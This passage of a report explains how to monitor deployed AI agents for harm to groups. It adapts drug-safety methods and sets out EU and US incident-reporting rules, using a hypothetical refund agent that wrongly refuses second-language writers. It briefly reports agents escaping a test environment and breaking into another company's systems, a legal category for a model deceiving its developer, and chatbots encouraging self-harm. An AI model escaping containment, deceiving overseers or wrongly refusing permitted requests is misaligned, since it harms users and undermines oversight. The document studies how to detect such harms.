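If a method is unbiased, about 5% of negative controls, which are drugs not believed to cause the condition being studied, should show a significant association at the 5% level. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) checked this for three published analyses by copying each design as closely as possible and applying it to negative controls.

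| Design | Condition | Absent effects that were significant | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort with propensity scores | Acute liver injury | 17 of 34 (50%) | 2 of 34 (6%) |
| Case-control | Upper gut bleeding | 33 of 46 (72%) | 5 of 46 (11%) |
| Self-controlled case series | Upper gut bleeding | 33 of 46 (72%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |

A case-control study compares past drug use in people with the condition and people without it. Both the case-control and self-controlled designs exaggerated risk so much that the average harmless drug appeared to more than double the rate of bleeding. Yet the self-controlled design did best in the OMOP experiments, which suggests that a company can't rely on a method's reputation and has to measure the method's bias in the company's own data.

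Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international research network, later tested methods for monitoring vaccines. In *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022) ran 25 versions of the usual designs on six vaccines or groups of vaccines in four American databases. Most methods raised far too many false alarms when tested on 93 outcomes that the vaccines should not affect.

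One of these outcomes was a bruised toe. In the four weeks after a swine flu vaccination, 14 people in one database had a bruised toe recorded, compared with 3.4 predicted from the previous year's rate. The ratio was 4.08, and the MaxSPRT score of 9.12 exceeded the threshold of 1.73. The self-controlled design gave a ratio of 1.07 for the same 14 cases. The expected count was evidently too low, and MaxSPRT can't correct for that.

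Checking whether the people being compared are similar can remove many of these errors. *Objective study validity diagnostics* covers 11,716 comparisons of blood pressure drugs on outcomes that should not differ. The 95% interval excluded "no difference" in 15.2% of them, about three times the expected 5%. Among the 1,633 comparisons that passed every check, the figure was 3.9%. One check alone lowered the figure to 4.7%. It required enough overlap between the two groups of patients that either drug would have been a plausible choice for many of them.

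The drawback is that most analyses fail these checks, about 86% of them in this case. *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy*, which examined a possible link between the diabetes drug and a rare eye disorder, began with 14 databases. Only 8 passed the checks for the comparison with other drugs, and 10 passed those for the self-controlled analysis. A company that adopted such checks would have to accept that its data can't answer some questions about its agent.

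### Empirical calibration

Researchers can also use the negative controls to correct the result, which is called empirical calibration. They run the same analysis on every control and take the logarithm of each estimated ratio. Without bias, these logarithms would scatter around 0 by about as much as their standard errors predict. The average shift away from 0 is the mean bias, μ. Any scatter beyond what the standard errors explain is the spread of the bias, τ, which reflects that the bias differs from one outcome to another. A new estimate is then compared with this distribution instead of with 0:

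calibrated z = (log of the estimated ratio − μ) / √(τ² + standard error²)

Suppose staff at the refund company audit 16,700 second-language writers before the update and 16,700 after it, and find 167 and 250 wrongful refusals. The ratio is 1.5, its logarithm is 0.405, and the standard error is √(1/167 + 1/250) = 0.10. The ordinary z-score is 0.405 / 0.10 = 4.05, which would happen by chance about once in 20,000 tries. But suppose negative controls show that such before-and-after comparisons have a mean bias of 0.10 and a spread of 0.20. Then

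calibrated z = (0.405 − 0.10) / √(0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.305 / 0.224 = 1.36

and the p-value rises to 0.17. Harmless changes would fairly often produce a ratio this far from the usual bias.

A larger audit would not make the result significant. Even if the standard error fell to zero, the calibrated z-score would reach only 0.305 / 0.20 = 1.5, below the usual 1.96. With this much bias, no ratio below about 1.64 could be significant at any sample size. The company would need a less biased comparison, such as an A/B test.

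Without calibration, more data can make false alarms more common. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, a large study from October 2026, had a typical bias of only about 6%. Yet 10 of its 22 negative controls were statistically significant before calibration, even at a threshold much stricter than 5%, and none were afterwards. Monitoring an agent with millions of users carries the same risk, because with that much data even a trivial bias becomes statistically significant.

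Calibration reduces false alarms but increases the number of real harms missed. When Schuemie and colleagues calibrated the three published results, the tuberculosis drug isoniazid still appeared to cause liver injury (p = 0.01). The link between the antidepressant sertraline and bleeding was no longer significant in either of the other two analyses (p = 0.71 and 0.84). Those two analyses could not distinguish sertraline from drugs that are presumed harmless, but this doesn't show that sertraline is safe.

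To measure how many real effects the methods would miss, Schuemie and colleagues created artificial effects by multiplying the estimates for their vaccine controls by 1.5, 2 and 4. After calibration, self-controlled designs were the quickest to detect small effects. Comparison with the previous year's rate did well for large effects, which stood out despite the method's bias. Almost no method detected 80% of the artificial effects within the study period. The researchers conclude that analysts who want to catch weak effects may have to tolerate more false alarms.

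*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines empirical calibration with MaxSPRT, so that repeated weekly tests can account for both chance and bias. Like all empirical calibration, the combined method assumes that the bias in the new estimate resembles the bias in the controls.

### Negative controls for an agent

A good negative control is an outcome that the product can't affect but that is subject to the same biases as the suspected harm. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the example of hospital admissions for injuries in a study of flu vaccines. If vaccinated people appear to have fewer injuries, they probably differed from unvaccinated people to begin with. A random number makes a poor control because it is unbiased in any analysis. For the refund company, the last digit of the order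 number would show no sign of bias even if the comparison were badly biased.

The company might consider these controls for its before-and-after comparison:

| Possible control | Bias it could reveal | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels the courier records as damaged | seasons, changes in what people buy | the courier changes how it records damage |
| Card payments declined by the bank | changes in who is shopping | refused customers stop buying |
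| Wrongful refusals by telephone staff | harder requests, changes in policy | customers refused by the agent call instead |
| The agent's own refusals around dates with no update | ordinary variation over time | the model's supplier changed it without notice |

The last control uses sham dates, as Hoffman and colleagues did in their study of drug warnings. The company should calculate every control only among second-language writers, because a bias that affects them may not affect other customers.

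It would need many controls, since ten would give only a rough estimate of τ. The studies above used between 22 and 93, apart from the much larger comparison of blood pressure drugs. For harms outside the company's records, researchers could use medical outcomes as controls. If users of a companion app appeared to have more appendicitis as well as more psychosis, a likely explanation would be differences in who uses the app or how often they see a doctor.

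*Negative controls and how to use them* describes another technique, which pairs an unaffected outcome with an exposure that does not affect the suspected harm. If only hidden confounders link the two, analysts can use the pair to estimate how much those confounders distort the main result. That condition would be hard to verify for an agent whose users change their behaviour after a bad experience.

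### Finding hidden groups in clinical AI

Researchers have also used medical AI to test ways of finding harmed groups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (October 2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues used 223,228 chest X-rays to study a model that looks for an enlarged heart. They trained the model on 80% of the images and used an algorithm to sort another 10% into 15 groups, each containing images with similar visual features and model predictions. They then measured the model's accuracy in each group on the last 10% and compared the results with those for groups based on recorded traits such as age, sex and race.

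| | Recorded traits | Groups found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 17 | 15 |
| Range of accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Share of enlarged hearts detected | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| Groups with significantly unusual accuracy | 8 | 11 |

In a group made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about one in ten enlarged hearts. Some groups had no clear link to any recorded trait, so checking the usual categories would not have found them.

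However, the comparison favours the algorithm, because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy ones. Sorting patients by the model's predictions will produce extreme figures like these even if the model treats no recognisable kind of patient worse. An accuracy of 61% is still a problem for the patients in the group, but it doesn't show what they have in common.

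Bissoto and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a problem with a known answer. They added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, more often on images of diseased hearts, so a model trained on these images learned to rely on the marks. The algorithm was not told about the marks, but it separated all four combinations of them and revealed the differences in accuracy. This shows only that the method can find a strong, visible pattern, because the researchers had made the marks highly influential. A refund agent's difficulty with unusual grammar might produce a much weaker pattern.

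A framework published in September 2026 gave less encouraging results. Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, used intensive care records to compare two models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The framework measures how much the models' AUCs differ within a group and combines this with the group's death rate:

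V = 0.25D + 0.25S + 0.5DS

D is the difference in AUC divided by 0.30, and S = 1 − e^(−3 × death rate). V is meant to show where the choice of model matters most, and it doesn't measure harm. In a group where 20% of patients die, V is 0.11 even if the two models perform equally well.

Bonsu chose 158 groups in advance. Nine had a difference in AUC clearly above the minimum he considered important, but only one of these, heart patients, was large enough for a reliable result. No group met the full criteria for high priority. The groups' ranking by V on one part of the data was almost unrelated to their ranking by AUC difference on another part (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement).

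Small groups were the main difficulty. In simulations with 25 patients and no true difference between the models, the method gave a false positive 61% of the time. It became more reliable at about 200 patients. Bonsu also calculated V for the 145 of 208 hospitals with at least 50 patients in the test data, and it ranged from 0.03 to 0.39. He concludes that each hospital should run its own audit, but much of this variation could be chance because some hospitals had so few patients.

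### Confirming a group on fresh data

A group found by searching looks worse than it is, because searching favors groups whose results were worse by chance. Suppose the refund company audits 2,000 customers in each of 1,000 groups, and the true rate of wrongful refusals is 1.0% in all of them. The average group will have 20 wrongful refusals, but the worst will probably have about 36. If the company tested that group alone, its rate would appear to be 80% above the average, with a p-value below 0.001. In another 2,000 customers from the same group, the company should expect only 20 wrongful refusals.

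The simplest protection is to divide customers at random, search for groups in one half and test the chosen group in the other. Bissoto and colleagues followed this principle by forming groups on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* points out that a rare group may disappear from one half. For counts, it describes an alternative called count splitting, which randomly divides each count into two parts. The two parts are independent if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, but real counts often vary more than that distribution predicts.

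Selective inference uses all the data both to search for differences and to test them, and adjusts the p-value to account for the search. These adjustments exist only for particular search algorithms, and they can make real differences harder to detect. Whichever method the company uses, it should choose the group, the metric and the threshold before looking at the confirmation data, because choosing them afterwards would amount to a second search.

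Splitting the data randomly in half protects against chance findings but not against bias. If a courier strike delayed parcels to one region, customers there would have more problems in both halves. Confirming a finding in an A/B test would protect against both.

### When a monitor should decline to answer

*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, October 2026) tests monitoring on simulated agents. It first shows that checks before an update can't show whether the update is safe if the danger depends on something the checks never observe. For example, a hospital's agent might give doctors temporary permission to export records. The agent passes every test, but after deployment another program keeps renewing some of the permissions. A hospital without that program would have the same test results.

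Any rule that uses only those results must treat both hospitals alike. If it makes no decision with probability r, it approves or blocks the update with probability 1 − r. Approval is wrong at one hospital and blocking is wrong at the other, so the two hospitals' error probabilities add up to 1 − r, and at least one of them is (1 − r) / 2 or more. A rule that makes no decision 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time at one of the hospitals.

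Behera and Payal's monitor instead uses new data on whether people in each group were harmed after the update. It calculates a range of plausible harm rates for each group and gives one of four answers:

| Answer | Condition |
|---|---|
| Deploy | the top of every group's range is at or below the permitted rate |
| Hold | the bottom of at least one group's range is above the permitted rate |
| Cannot determine | neither of these is true, or a required group has no data |
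| Unsupported | the operator has declared that the data are biased or the target has shifted |

After n outcomes from a group, the range extends above and below the observed rate by

√(ln[2 × number of groups × n(n + 1) / α] / 2n)

where α is the permitted chance that any range ever misses the true rate. The n(n + 1) term pays for checking after every outcome.

The guarantee holds only if the list of groups is fixed in advance, outcomes are independent, and each group's harm rate stays constant. Whether data are missing must also be unrelated to harm. Complaints from second-language writers would violate this condition if customers who were wrongly refused left without complaining, but a random audit would satisfy it. The monitor can't detect such violations, and it doesn't protect groups left off the list.

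The researchers built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, one safe and one harmful, with identical records before the update. Nine rules that used only those records made the same decision for both members of every pair. With 20,000 new observations, the monitor classified all the pairs correctly. In a harder test, Behera and Payal varied the size of the affected group, the distance from the permitted rate of 15%, and the share of outcomes observed. The monitor was reliable in only 4 of 18 settings. It had not reached a decision after 20,000 observations in about 70% of runs, but it almost never approved a harmful update.

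The monitor would be far too slow for the refund company. Suppose it monitors two groups, second-language writers and everyone else, sets α to 5% and permits a rate of 1.25%. To show that a rate of 1.5% exceeds this limit, the company would need to audit about 2.7 million second-language writers, which is 27 months of the group's traffic. It would need so many because the monitor's formula allows for as much variation as an event that happens half the time, and rare events vary much less. A beta-binomial method that the researchers also tested accounts for this and would need roughly 40,000 audits here. It was reliable in 9 of the 18 settings.

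### Which methods have been tested on agents

No published study seems to have validated any of these monitoring methods against a set of known harms from a deployed agent. The evidence with known answers comes from elsewhere:

| Method | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Disproportionality ratios | drugs |
| Comparisons in health records, with calibration | drugs and vaccines |
| Sequential tests of harm reports | the myocarditis replay and simulated mortgage complaints |
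| CLASH, for stopping experiments early | simulated trials |
| Algorithms that search for hidden groups | a chest X-ray classifier, including artificial marks |
| The group harm monitor | simulated agents |

The sequential tests of Reddit posts concerned a deployed chatbot, but the researchers had no list of harms known to be present or absent to check the results against. A/B tests need such a list less because random assignment removes confounding, and companies have used these tests on working AI products.

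The refund company could test its monitoring by adding artificial harms to copies of old records. It could take audited decisions from a period without an update and, in each copy, relabel a random 0.5% of second-language writers as wrongly refused. If the monitoring raised an alarm in 80 of 100 such copies, it would detect a harm of this size about 80% of the time. Unaltered records from other periods without an update would show how often it raises false alarms. The test would harm no users, and the records would keep the real seasonal patterns, faults and changes in user mix that simulations leave out.

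The company could test whether its auditors recognise a wrongful refusal when they read one, which planted labels would not show. It could add requests with known correct answers to the cases they review, some written in fluent prose and others in the style of someone writing in a second language.

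## The data that surveillance needs and what the law requires

Almost every method described so far needs data with one row for each request the company's agent handles, including all the requests where nothing goes wrong, because those make up most of the denominator.

### The minimum record

| Field | Sample row for the refund agent | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| User or household | customer 48213 | counting people instead of messages, and comparing people with themselves |
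| Model version and settings | version 7, instructions 31, assigned at random | A/B tests, staged rollouts and any other comparison of versions |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:07 | sequential tests, and checking that the harm came after the update |
| Task | refund of $40 for a late parcel | adjusting for user mix |
| Actions taken | looked up the order, refused the refund | separating the agent's decisions from those of staff, and rerunning the request |
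| Group traits | writes in a second language (self-reported), uses a phone, customer since 2024 | any comparison between groups |
| Outcome | wrongly refused (audited 20 November) | any harm rate |
| Reports | none by 3 December | reporting ratios, and estimates of who stays silent |

Several of these fields are easy to get wrong. The version field should record the agent's instructions and tools, whether a safety filter passed the request to a different model, and whether the company assigned the version at random or the customer chose it. If two people share an account and only one writes in a second language, a trait recorded per account will be wrong for one of them.

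The outcome is the field that takes the most work to record, so staff can check only a sample of requests. They will probably check appeals more often than other refusals, so the company also has to record each request's probability of being checked. Suppose the agent refuses 10,000 requests. Staff check all 200 refusals that customers appeal and find 120 wrongful ones, then check one in 50 of the other 9,800 and find 9. Wrongful refusals make up 33% of the 396 that staff checked. But each of the 9 found among the refusals without an appeal represents 50 refusals, so the best estimate is 120 + 450 = 570 wrongful refusals, or 5.7% of the 10,000.

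### Counting use as well as harm

Outsiders rarely have such records. They usually see only a count of incidents, which is the product of three numbers:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

A rise in the count could come from any of the three. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates use and harm separately. Its main example covers conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

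| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of harmful conversations rose, but use grew faster, so harm per use fell. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they give it a probability of 59%, compared with 10% for an increase in harm per use and 32% for no clear answer.

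News-based records would have given a very different impression. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers' software estimated that these entries described 2 harms in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. The increase came almost entirely from two entries that summarised large numbers of cases.

The estimates in the table depend heavily on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 0.15% of users had such conversations every week in both years, and that all chatbots replied as ChatGPT did. They took the share of bad replies, about 60% until July 2025 and 8% from October, from OpenAI's evaluations of its own models. They therefore assumed the fall in harm per use based on those evaluations, and nobody observed it in real conversations.

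The average could also hide a harmed group. Suppose teenagers had 5% of the conversations in both years, and the share of their conversations that were harmful rose from 60% to 80%. Harmful conversations with teenagers would have quadrupled, from 120,000 to 480,000, without changing any figure in the table. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest a separate analysis of teenagers.

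The refund company would have a different problem with this framework, because the published classifier treats a change of less than about 5% as flat and returns no classification if either use or harm per use is flat. The number of second-language writers stays at 100,000 a month, so even if their wrongful refusals doubled, the result would be "unclassifiable". A company with steady traffic should look at the rate of harm per use instead.

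### A shared vocabulary of harms

MedDRA, the shared dictionary of drug side effects, has five levels, from 27 broad classes such as gastrointestinal disorders down to tens of thousands of specific terms. An analyst can move up a level when there are too few cases of one symptom.

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose grouping problems differently, by what the model was doing, such as summarising, translating or extracting information. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from appointments and write instructions for patients going home. Each task has too few cases of missing information to stand out, but together the cases show that the model leaves things out when its input is too long.

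This kind of pooling can make a weak pattern clear. Suppose each of the three tasks normally has 20 such errors a month and now has 28. Each rise is 1.8 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Together, the tasks have 84 errors when 60 were expected, a rise of 3.1 standard deviations.

MedDRA's terms describe what happened to the patient, while these categories describe what the model did. A company needs to code both. If the refund agent misreads a second-language writer's request and refuses it, the company can use the code "refund wrongly refused" to compare its harm rate with other companies' rates, and engineers can use "misread the request" to decide where to look. Pooling data across tasks won't reveal a harmed group, however, if the analyst also pools all the customers. Kellogg and colleagues have not tested their proposal on real data, and they say the list of capabilities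 and the alarm thresholds still need work.

### Combining results without combining records

Kellogg and colleagues also want hospitals that use the same models to monitor them together. The hospitals would have to log their AI use in a standard format, such as the proposed MedLog protocol, but would not have to share data.

The FDA's Sentinel system already does something similar for drugs. Each participating insurer or health system converts its records to a common data model, a set of tables with the same columns and codes everywhere. Sentinel's coordinating centre sends them all the same program. They run it on their own computers and usually return only summary results, so the full patient records stay where they are.

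Suppose three shops use refund agents built on the same model. Before the model's developer updates it, each shop audits 2,000 customers who write in a second language and finds 20 wrongful refusals. After the update, each audits 2,000 such customers and finds 30. For each shop, the ratio of the rate after the update to the rate before is 1.5, with a 95% interval of 0.85 to 2.64, so no shop can rule out chance from its own data. The shops can pool their counts without sharing any customer's record, which gives 60 wrongful refusals before the update and 90 after, and narrows the interval to 1.08 to 2.08.

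Data in a common format can still differ in meaning. If one shop counts partial refunds as refusals and the others don't, the combined rate is hard to interpret. Analysts also can't tell from totals whether the same person appears in two shops' data. But a network could reveal changes that no shop knew about. Kellogg and colleagues point out that hospitals may not learn when a vendor updates a model, and a jump in refusals at several shops in the same week would suggest an update.

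### Knowing who is in the group

A company can't find harm to a group without knowing who belongs to it, and privacy law gives some of the most relevant traits its strictest protection. In the EU, these include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The strictest rules don't cover language or age, so the refund company could record them more easily. Those rules would probably apply, though, if the company used language to infer ethnic origin.

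Until 2026, the EU AI Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using protected traits to look for bias. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act's new *Article 4a* extends this legal basis to other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use them. The bias must be likely to threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The provider or deployer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the traits, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends.

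The article does not require anyone to look for bias. According to the National Law Review, EU data protection bodies asked in January 2026 that any such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The conditions seem to suit a single audit better than continuous surveillance, because a company that deletes the traits after fixing one problem would have to collect them again to check later updates.

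The four main ways to find out who is in a group each add their own error. The table shows how large the harm to second-language writers might appear after the update, when the true gap between their rate of wrongful refusals and everyone else's is 0.5 percentage points.

| Method | Assumed error | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Customers state their language | 60% of the more fluent half answer, but only 20% of the less fluent half | 0.25 points |
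| Software infers it | finds 80% of the group and wrongly adds 5% of everyone else | 0.22 points |
| A trusted third party supplies it | attaches 10% of traits to a random customer | 0.45 points |
| Secure computation | adds random noise to the totals | 0.5 points, plus or minus the noise |

The first row assumes that the update harms only the less fluent half of the group, whose rate rises to 2.0%. These users are also the least likely to answer the question, so asking in several languages would help.

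Inferring the trait covers everyone, but the software in the table labels 175,000 customers as second-language writers, of whom only 80,000 (45.7%) really are. Among the customers it doesn't label, 1.1% are. If the company knows these shares, it can recover the true gap:

0.22 / (0.457 − 0.011) = 0.5

This works only if the software's errors are unrelated to harm. Software that looks for unusual grammar might mainly identify customers the agent misunderstands, so the company would overestimate the harm to the group as a whole.

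A third party, such as a statistics office, could hold data on users' traits and tell the company only the rate of harm in each group. Errors in matching records may be more common for people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, which could hide harm to them. The EU AI Act's ban on access by other parties seems to leave little room for this arrangement for protected traits.

Secure computation uses cryptography to calculate a total without revealing the individual entries. In a simple version, a customer's phone records whether the customer belongs to the group as 1 or 0. It splits that number into two random-looking numbers that add up to it and sends one to each of two organisations. Each organisation adds up its numbers for all wrongly refused customers, and only the sum of the two results shows how many belong to the group. The method keeps each customer's membership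 private, but it can't correct a customer's wrong answer and it makes individual cases harder to investigate.

Because several exact totals together can still expose one person, the organisations may add noise for differential privacy. With ε = 1, the typical noise in a single count is about 1.4 refusals, which hardly matters in a group with 1,500 refusals. If the same ε must cover 1,000 counts and they divide it equally, which is the simplest method, the noise in each count rises to about 1,400, nearly three times the 500 extra refusals caused by the update. Searching many groups therefore conflicts with protecting every member.

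### What NIST found missing

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines findings from the workshops with a review of 87 papers. It describes gaps in nearly every field of the minimum record.

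Participants said that organisations know too little about who uses their systems, for example whether users are children or doctors. Logs are scattered across separate computer systems, which makes it hard to reconstruct what an agent did. Correct answers for judging its outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. There are no trusted standards for what to measure, and each incident database has its own criteria.

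One participant asked how to tell whether certain groups have a disproportionate number of adverse events. Rao and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with harms spread over thousands of people that may be impossible to observe in any one of them, and offer no method for either. The report collects opinions and published claims, so it doesn't show how common each gap is, but it is good evidence that practitioners have no agreed procedure for finding harm to a group.

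### The EU AI Act

Two duties in the EU AI Act resemble drug safety surveillance. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform in use, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The definition would cover an agent that decided benefit claims, but almost certainly not a similar agent that handled refunds for an online shop.

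Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the requirements for them, so in practice the monitoring and reporting duties seem to be postponed too. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk obligations as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so whether they stay exempt may depend on whether a routine model update counts as a significant change.

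The monitoring duty could capture many small harms to one group, because it involves analysing data on ordinary use even when there has been no disaster. But as Mengesha and colleagues note, the law doesn't specify how to analyse the data, and a provider might comply by tracking only averages. The European Commission has to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. If the template included harm rates by group, it would probably help small groups more than the reporting duty does.

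The reporting duty mainly covers severe events, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure, but it also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, including laws against discrimination. Many small harms to one group could qualify if together they amounted to illegal discrimination. Providers must report most incidents within 15 days of learning of them, deaths within 10 days, and a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries, within two days. The provision on widespread infringements is the closest to the refund example.

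The deadlines start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. No single wrongful refusal is a serious incident, and the pattern becomes visible only when someone compares the groups, so a provider that never compares them has nothing to report. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance on these reports, names early detection of risks as one of the reports' aims, but a provider has to detect this kind of harm before it can report it.

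National authorities must pass the reports on to the Commission, and some providers will report directly to its AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the reports, so outside researchers may never be able to look for disproportionality.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

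### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that both laws define the term identically and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The highest threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

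Neither law would cover the refund case. The shop did not develop a frontier model, and the extra wrongful refusals cost customers $240,000 a year, far below the $1 billion threshold.

The laws may not require companies to report even dramatic events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws required a report, partly because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU's law covered this incident but might not cover future ones.

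In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor and published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended adverse event reporting to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. They argued that existing regulators could often act on the reports without new AI-specific powers. They also suggested that thresholds for such rules could depend on a system's effects, such as its number of users, as well as on the computing power used to train it. SB 53, signed three months later, adopted reporting only for the most extreme risks.

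### Who should collect the reports

*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) proposed that the US Congress create a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures and harms. A public hub would not depend on the goodwill of the company at fault, but it would still need exposure data from companies.

In October 2026 the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University published a memo on New York's law. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise its argument that rules based on the computing power used in training can't account for agents. They would judge risk by how independently an agent acts, where it is used and which tools it has. They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of a freely downloadable model can't see what happens when others use it.

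Data about the refund agent is split across the supply chain. The shop knows which customers it refused, and the model's developer knows when the model changed. A law that covers only the developer misses the shop, which has the outcome data.

Matias and Zhang add that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend cheaper ways to report and strict standards on conflicts of interest. They also warn that no standards exist for AI incident reports or for analyzing them, so even honest reports would be unreliable.

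Companies object to the cost of monitoring, and Rao and colleagues heard that some may avoid it for that reason. For the refund company, storing a row for each request costs very little, but checking outcomes is expensive. Suppose staff need five minutes per request and cost $30 an hour. Checking 7,700 requests from second-language writers and 7,700 from other customers would cost $38,500, almost twice what the customers lose in a month. Using a classifier to select requests, as described in the section on logs, would reduce the cost to about $14,500. A company with two million customers a month could probably afford either amount, but a small shop might need a shared service.

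Trade secrets are a better argument against publishing full logs than against monitoring. Distributed queries return totals without revealing how a model works, although the number of customers using an agent may be commercially sensitive. Rao and colleagues also argue that the law may prevent a company from sharing logs, because they may contain personal data that can't be shared without consent and the company may have promised business customers to keep their data private.

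Liability may be the hardest objection to answer, because a company that calculates the harm to a group creates evidence that the victims could use in court. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, with clear rules on confidentiality. They also warn that if only companies that assess their risks have to report them, companies have a reason to assess them less carefully. They say the law should therefore also set a minimum standard for the assessment. In US drug regulation, a manufacturer's report of a side effect does not count as an admission that the drug caused it. A similar rule for AI would make reporting less risky but would not stop customers from suing over the harm.
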